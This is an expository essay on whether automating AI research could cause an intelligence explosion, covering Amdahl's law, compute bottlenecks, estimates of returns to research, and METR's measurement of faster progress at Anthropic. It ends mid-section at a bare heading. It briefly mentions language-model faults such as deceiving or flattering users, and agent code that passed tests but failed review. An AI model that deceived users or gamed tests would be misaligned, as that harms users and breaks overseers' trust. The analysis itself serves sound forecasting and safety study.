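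There is one sign of a threshold of skill below which a system's changes to itself do more harm than good. The Self-Taught Optimizer got better with GPT-4 and worse with weaker models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which letting a model design its own improvement process beat the alternatives with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. A system just above the threshold may still improve only slowly, as Christiano argued about crossing *k* = 1.

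The flattening of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the scores have a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that if a score starts at *V* and cannot exceed *B*, future gains can total at most *B* − *V*, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. If every round cut a system's errors to a quarter of what they were, its score would go from 20 percent to 80, 95 and then 98.75. The first round would bring about three-quarters of the total gain, although every round removed the same share of the remaining errors. This cannot be the whole explanation for *CoEvoBench*, where most scores levelled off far below 100 percent. But some of the flattening may be like the chess program's, whose chance of winning levelled off while its Elo rating kept rising.

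A system that cannot change its underlying model has less room to improve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that each model has a best possible performance, whatever scaffold surrounds it, and that a better scaffold can only bring the system closer to that limit. New tools might still produce a burst of progress along the way. The researchers propose testing this by adding abilities to a scaffold one at a time around an unchanged model, but they have not run the experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved around, but the system could not make that upgrade itself. Its performance curve therefore cannot show what would happen if self-improvement included training a better model.

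Narrow tests also limit what these results show. A system that learns to fix more bugs may be no better at identifying which module it lacks. The *Hyperagents* experiment with a new subject addresses this directly, but a program could score the answers in every subject it used.

A stronger experiment would repeat the ignition test many times, putting each improved agent in charge of the next round and letting it train its own successor. It would measure the cost of each equal improvement on a scale without a maximum. If that cost kept falling, premise 4 would hold over the range tested, and a sudden drop at some level of skill would be evidence of a threshold. Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough runs to get a conclusive result for even one round of a much cheaper loop. Only the large AI laboratories can afford to train a new leading model every round, and people there still do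 some of the work.

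## What happens when the last human step is automated

Suppose a research project at an AI laboratory takes one researcher 100 hours. The researcher spends 99 of those hours reading, programming, running small experiments and analysing the results, and one hour deciding what to try. AI agents then take over the 99 hours of work and do it a thousand times as fast, in about six minutes. The project now takes about 66 minutes, and the agents are idle for 60 of them while the researcher decides. If the next version of the agents can also decide what to try, with the same speedup, the whole project takes about six minutes.

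This is the strongest case for an abrupt speed-up. The laboratory becomes eleven times as fast when the new agents arrive, even though they may be only slightly more able than the old ones. The example also supports something like premise 5, which looked weak because partial forms of the ability to create modules have turned out to be useful. Here the partial form makes the project 91 times as fast, but a person still limits the pace, and removing that person helps far more than any earlier improvement.

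### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about hardware in 1967. If part of a program has to run one step at a time, that part limits how much faster the program can get, however many processors share the rest. The usual formula is

speed-up = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*)

where *s* is the share of the original work time that machines take over and *a* is how many times as fast they do it. The term 1 − *s* is the time people still need, and *s*/*a* is the time the machines need. In the example, *s* is 0.99 and *a* is 1,000, so the speed-up is 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91.

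The table compares three laboratories. In the last column, waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up took a fifth of the original time, and the percentages apply to the other four-fifths.

| Share of human work automated | Machines 20 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 17 | 91 | 4.8 |
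| 99.9% | 19.6 | 500 | 4.96 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 | 4.98 |

Only the middle laboratory gets a jump at the end. When people do the last one percent of the work and there is no waiting, automating that work multiplies the pace by 0.99 + 0.01*a*, where *a* is the machines' speed relative to people's. The pace rises about 11-fold if the machines are 1,000 times as fast as people, but only 1.2-fold if they are 20 times as fast. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting, automation can speed up the work at most fivefold, and the laboratory has almost reached that limit before it automates the last human step.

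The argument therefore depends on how fast machines do the work and how much of it involves waiting for slow steps. Speedups of hundreds of times are plausible where a computer can check the results. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic's agents took 11 days, about 166 times as fast if five years was a fair estimate. But a proof assistant checks work quickly, whereas a large training run can take months, and a faster researcher does not make the chips run faster.

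### Why the last step may be small

The researcher's remaining hour consists of several tasks, such as choosing between ideas, noticing that a result looks wrong and approving the use of expensive chips. Agents may take these over one at a time. If the human part of the project halved every six months, the speed-up would rise from 91 times to 167, 286, 445 and 616 over two years. This growth would be fast but continuous, and people at the laboratory would see it coming.

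*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this gradual decline in human-only tasks in an economic model. In the model, a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the amount of AI research work that each unit of compute provides by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If μ is 1, each doubling of the level of technology halves the human share, which never reaches zero, so there is no last step to automate. The model also treats research tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Running more copies of the same agent therefore helps less and less unless the agents also learn to do more of the tasks.

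The model assumes a smooth decline, but a laboratory's own rules could make the decline abrupt. Managers might require a person to approve every experiment until they trusted the agents, then drop the requirement in a single day. If approvals had been the bottleneck, the pace of research would jump that day even though no AI system had improved.

Laboratories can also rearrange the work. Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task, but people do more of the tasks that become easier. A researcher who used to spend an hour choosing the best of ten ideas could have agents try all ten at once and spend ten minutes reading the results. The project would then take about 16 minutes instead of 66. Automating the last human step would still cut the time to six minutes, but the speedup would be less than threefold instead of elevenfold. Starting a second project while the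 agents work on the first would help much less, because the researcher is already busy for 60 of every 66 minutes.

John Gustafson answered Amdahl similarly in 1988 by pointing out that people with more processors usually run bigger problems rather than the same problem faster. But trying ten ideas instead of one takes ten times as much compute, so a laboratory that saves its researchers' time this way may run short of chips instead.

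### Compute in place of people

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four shortages that could slow a self-improvement loop. Human labour is scarce if agents can do only part of the research. Compute can be scarce for experiments, for running the agents, and for training the next model. Automating the last human step would end the labour shortage but not any shortage of compute.

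How much the other inputs matter depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Careful researchers can design a better test, choose more promising ideas or learn from a small model before they try a large one, but at some point they have to run the experiment. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits the result. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labour beyond that proportion is useless without extra compute.

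A standard formula for research effort is

effort = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, including the labour of AI agents, and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). The next table holds compute fixed and gives both inputs equal weight. It shows what happens if a laboratory has already made its labour ten times as productive and then automates the last step, which makes it 1,000 times as productive.

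| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 61 times |

The same hundredfold jump in labour has a small effect in the first row and a very large one in the third. (The first row is another case of Amdahl's law, because with σ at 0.5 and equal weights the formula gives the speed-up from automating half the work.) So even someone who is sure that the last human step will be automated suddenly needs a rough value for σ to predict whether AI progress will jump.

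Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. σ measures how easily a company can replace researchers with compute, and they reasoned that a company that can do this easily will do so when researchers become relatively expensive. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using about 20 percent more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. They gathered data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that AI did none of the research in that period.

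Their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had used far more of it per researcher, so the two looked like good substitutes. But leading models also grew much larger over the decade. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to that size, each useful experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis counting these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the recipe case.

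The two results conflict sharply, and the data cannot settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second analysis, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first result is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar answers, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

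If σ is below 1, their model allows software alone to cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers would eventually cause one by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The choice of analysis reflects uncertainty about how much research depends on large experiments. These would matter less if AI became better than people at predicting from small models what will work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small tests would have understated its value, which suggests that such predictions could be hard.

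### How much AI speeds up research now

Direct measurements could get around some of these problems, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took about 20 percent longer with AI, though Dubach (2026) notes that they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR (2025) also had an agent attempt some of the same tasks by itself. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review, so somebody still had to read and fix it.

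METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and this time AI seems to have helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports an average speed-up of 6 percent. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. These figures are probably too low, because many more developers refused to take part as they did not want to work without AI, so the trial tended to lose the people AI helped most (METR, 2026). Some participants also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR no longer regards the trial as a reliable guide.

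Amdahl's law accounts for part of the gap between impressive coding tools and modest savings. Dubach estimates that writing code is 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. Even if writing code took no time, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

Laboratories use much stronger agents than those developers had, and for a wider range of work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveys also have weaknesses. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions, the way it framed them, and people's poor record at estimating such speed-ups.

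By the summer the company was unsure whether it had reached a factor of two. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the gain from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report was less confident. It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

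The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

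Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which exaggerated the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, Mowshowitz thinks the jump no longer explains the data and the rate itself has risen.

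Faster progress does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Reasoning models had already changed the trend once, and METR believes that factors other than AI's own contribution helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and much else. According to METR, the company's stated reason was to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

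### What a doubling of progress implies

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
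3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra calls the tenfold result very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. A team of ten would get far less done, because its members spend much of their time coordinating and repeating each other's work.

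The second step assumes a value for σ. Suppose that algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast because research effort has risen by the same factor. With equal weights, labour must be 6.25 times as productive if σ is 1, and 4.7 times as productive if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, no increase in labour productivity would be enough, because fixed compute would limit the gain to a factor of two. The measured acceleration is therefore some evidence about σ.

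In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that labour has already produced a roughly twofold speed-up, and thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists have defended. It does not rule out a bottleneck that appears a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Laboratories were also adding compute throughout the year, so the test is less clean than one with fixed compute. In a revised version, Davidson adds that the cause might be better coding agents or better performance across AI research as a whole.

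Cotra's estimate also gives an idea of how large the last step might be. If labour is ten times as productive and the tasks have stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that AI has taken over at least 90 percent of the original work. If agents do their part 20 times as fast as people, automating the rest would only double the laboratory's labour, and research effort would rise by about 40 percent with σ at 1 and equal weights. If they do it 1,000 times as fast, labour would rise a hundredfold and research effort tenfold. A jump is still possible on these figures, but only if agents are hundreds of times as fast as people and have enough compute to make use of that speed.

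### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treated METR's report as a reason to move its forecasts forward by more than a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, starts from a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This figure comes from METR's 1.9, assuming AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the extra 0.9. That acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

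Their main forecast concerns a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

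They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date of the superhuman researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in the ability to choose good experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up gained from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
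| Run their full model and keep the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up further automation. The date moves later when Lifland and colleagues also require the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is rapid, but slower than in the typical run that reaches 1.7 by November. The straight-line method may be more striking, since it reaches 2027 without assuming any further acceleration.

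The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on one company's data, and METR's redacted report influenced the forecasters more than anything else did. Before the forecasters saw it, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues mostly ask where the model went wrong and have reached no firm conclusion. The measurement could also be too high. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3, of which AI's share would be about 1.2, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

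The forecast milestone could also be reached before the last human step is automated. A company might prefer AI researchers alone to people alone while a mixed team still did better than either, because people remained useful for a few decisions. The same is true of the group's other milestone, the Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It is reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but the company could well want to keep both. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because some necessary human work may remain, reaching either milestone need not bring the jump that Amdahl's law allows when *s* reaches 1.

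### Clear measures and research judgement

People will probably keep the work that is hardest to check the longest. In software engineering, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, half the time, fairly difficult programming tasks that take people years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Even among these, the tasks that AI could complete 90 percent of the time would be ones that take people more like hours or days.

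Two studies from August 2026 show a similar contrast in AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten faults that language models can have, such as deceiving users, flattering them or giving in to attempts to get round their safety training. Public benchmarks measure all ten. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models and looked for changes that improved several safety scores at once without greatly reducing general ability.

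The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, and agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started without them. In this kind of work, deciding what to try now takes almost no time, because agents can try many things and keep what scores best. However, people had already decided which faults mattered and built the tests for them.

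*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the other kind of work by giving models pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asking which one experienced researchers would prefer. To make the answers dependable, the researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly confident were kept. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another experienced researcher and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60 percent figure has a standard error of about five points, so Fable 5 was about two standard errors better than guessing.

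Another test points the other way. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared the next steps people chose in real research sessions with steps proposed by AI. Judges preferred the AI's step in 50 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60 percent with Claude Mythos. An agent partway through a project can reason from results, whereas a proposed project can be judged only on its promise, so models could be good at choosing the next step and still be poor at choosing the project. If so, the human hour in the example at the start of this section will disappear in stages. AI will first take over the many small decisions within a project, while a person will still choose which projects deserve the laboratory's chips.

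## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Automating the last human step would speed up AI research once. Whether it would then keep accelerating on its own depends on premise 4, which holds that each round of improvement allows another at least as large or as quick. The philosopher David Chalmers called a similar idea the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain class, making a system more intelligent makes the systems it can design more intelligent by the same amount.

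Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the problem as one of returns on investment, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back when it invests thinking in improving its own thinking. He compares this return to *k*, the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in Fermi's nuclear pile, where a small rise past 1 made the reaction self-sustaining. He says he is not arguing by analogy, and notes that an AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

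Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In a "fizzle", *k* is far below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the investment. An AI that invested 1,000 units of work would get back 6.908 units. If it then invested all 1,006.908 units, it would get back 6.915, and further reinvestment would add almost nothing. In "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for a new chip factory.

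Yudkowsky thought an explosion more likely. Part of his evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could do this. Neither observation is a measure of the returns on AI research, and he admitted that the first was heavily oversimplified. He wanted people to state their views as curves precise enough for historical data to refute, and economists have since begun to do roughly that.

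### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, or one and a half times as many.

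| Doubling | Researchers | Papers (tripling) | Months | Papers (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows down when the papers triple, because the work grows faster than the workforce. It speeds up when they grow by half, because the workforce then grows faster than the work. In that second case, any number of doublings takes no more than eight months in total, so the arithmetic implies infinite efficiency eight months after the start. Nobody expects this, so the example must stop being realistic before then.

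The general version adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for crowding, since researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of *A* falls by about 29 percent each time *A* doubles.

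While people do the research, *L* does not depend on *A*. When AI does all of it on fixed compute, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation, with the fixed compute absorbed into *c*, gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns parameter *r* = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.)

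The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and shows how long ten doublings take, which is about a thousandfold gain.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 7 years |

Premise 4 is true in the top row and false in the bottom row, at least if the size of a round means its percentage gain. The long-run difference is enormous, because the top row's equation reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. But *A* passes through every level in all three rows, and the first few doublings look much the same. If *r* rose from 0.99 to 1.01, nobody would notice for a long time. Premise 4 alone therefore supports fast continuous growth more than it supports a jump.

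The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25 also give an *r* of 1.2, but each doubling then takes 97 percent as long as the one before, instead of 93 percent.

A high *r* also does not cause an explosion unless the product of the research can itself do the research. Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those returns are far above 1, but hardware progress did not explode in this sense, because better chips did not produce proportionally more chip designers.

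Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because AI would start with an enormous workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate its size by dividing the roughly 10 trillion word-pieces that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. They get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models do.

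Forethought illustrates the effect with an example in which the first doubling takes one month and there is no crowding. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Someone who rejects premise 4 could therefore still expect large gains in the first year.

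### Estimates of *r*

No laboratory has yet automated all of its research, so estimates of *r* are based on data about human researchers. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles. Economists can estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. For example, the typical computer science algorithm has improved by about 28 percent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and the number of computer science degrees have grown by about 7 percent a year. The ratio of these rates suggests an *r* of about 4. Forethought warns that this figure in particular deserves little trust. Most of its other estimates come from Epoch AI.

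| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be below 1. It also measures the computing needed to train a system, while the model depends on the computing needed to run one.

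Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement, with little data behind most of the adjustments. They thought that fine-tuning and better scaffolds might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, since these gains multiply those from better training. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while an automated laboratory would have fixed compute. Leaving crowding aside, each doubling would take twice as long as the last if *r* were 0.5, and about 71 percent as long if it were 2, so the range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

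Later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presented a fuller model. Besides *r*, it needs values for the initial speed-up from automation, how much parallel researchers get in each other's way, and how far software is from the limits of what it can achieve on given hardware. The distance to those limits matters because *r* must eventually fall below 1, and reach zero once no improvement is left to find. One commenter on the paper objected that readers may mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence. The commenter accepted that crude guesses can be useful, but thought the paper did far too little to stress how crude they were. The criticism seems fair for the forecasts of size and speed, but it has less force against the equation, which at least makes clear which facts would settle the dispute.

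Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* from Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, about as long as training efficiency now takes to double, then after roughly 17 months software would be about 360 times as efficient and progress would be ten times as fast. Efficiency in the equation would become infinite less than two months later.

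The λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because it implies that researchers make one another more productive. Doubling their number would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord makes the usual assumption that λ cannot exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years instead of 17 months. With a λ of 0.6, it takes about three years. All three are fast by historical standards, but a government would find three years far more useful than 17 months.

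The estimates of *r* may be too high, because compute and research grew together and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. The Transformer's advantage, for example, grew with the size of the model, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would not get that sort of gain. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. They may undervalue capability too, since a great many mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. The measure of research effort could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field.

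These values of *r* apply to conditions like those of the past. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold when the workforce grows a thousandfold. They may not, because some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes some possible experiments. A company could give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute, using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. An experiment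 could separate the effects of labour and compute, which is hard to do with historical data because the two grew together. It could also help show how much of a bottleneck compute is. Compute could limit the speed-up to about thirtyfold under one set of assumptions in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

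An *r* estimated this way describes a laboratory with no human researchers, but the loop could become self-sustaining while people still work there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In the paper's main calculation, whether progress is self-sustaining depends on the product of three numbers.

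1. The percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 percent of growth in research effort.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms improve by 1 percent.

Progress sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The economists set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the third at about 6.5, counting one point on the index as one unit of growth in capability. The second number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

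The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. The economists think this estimate is too high, but even if it is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point, compounded.

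However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the return on each point. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20 percent in total, the last eight would have raised it by 16 percent each, which is just above the threshold. The economists themselves say the return has been rising.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the measurement. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only 7 percent, less than the 9 percent. But research effort may recently have grown faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. So the calculation shows which quantities a laboratory should measure, but it is weak evidence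 that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses three times reduces the total from 100 to 75, 62.5 and then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33 percent, then 20 percent, then 11 percent, even though AI improves its process by the same factor each time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It seems most likely where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster. Acceleration is also temporary when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

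Better AI also leads to further improvements through the economy, by earning money that buys more chips and data. In the economists' model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, so progress can accelerate even if the software loop's *r* is below 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would be enough if the economic loops contributed another 0.3. But the economic loops are slower, because data centres take time to build.

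### Generation time

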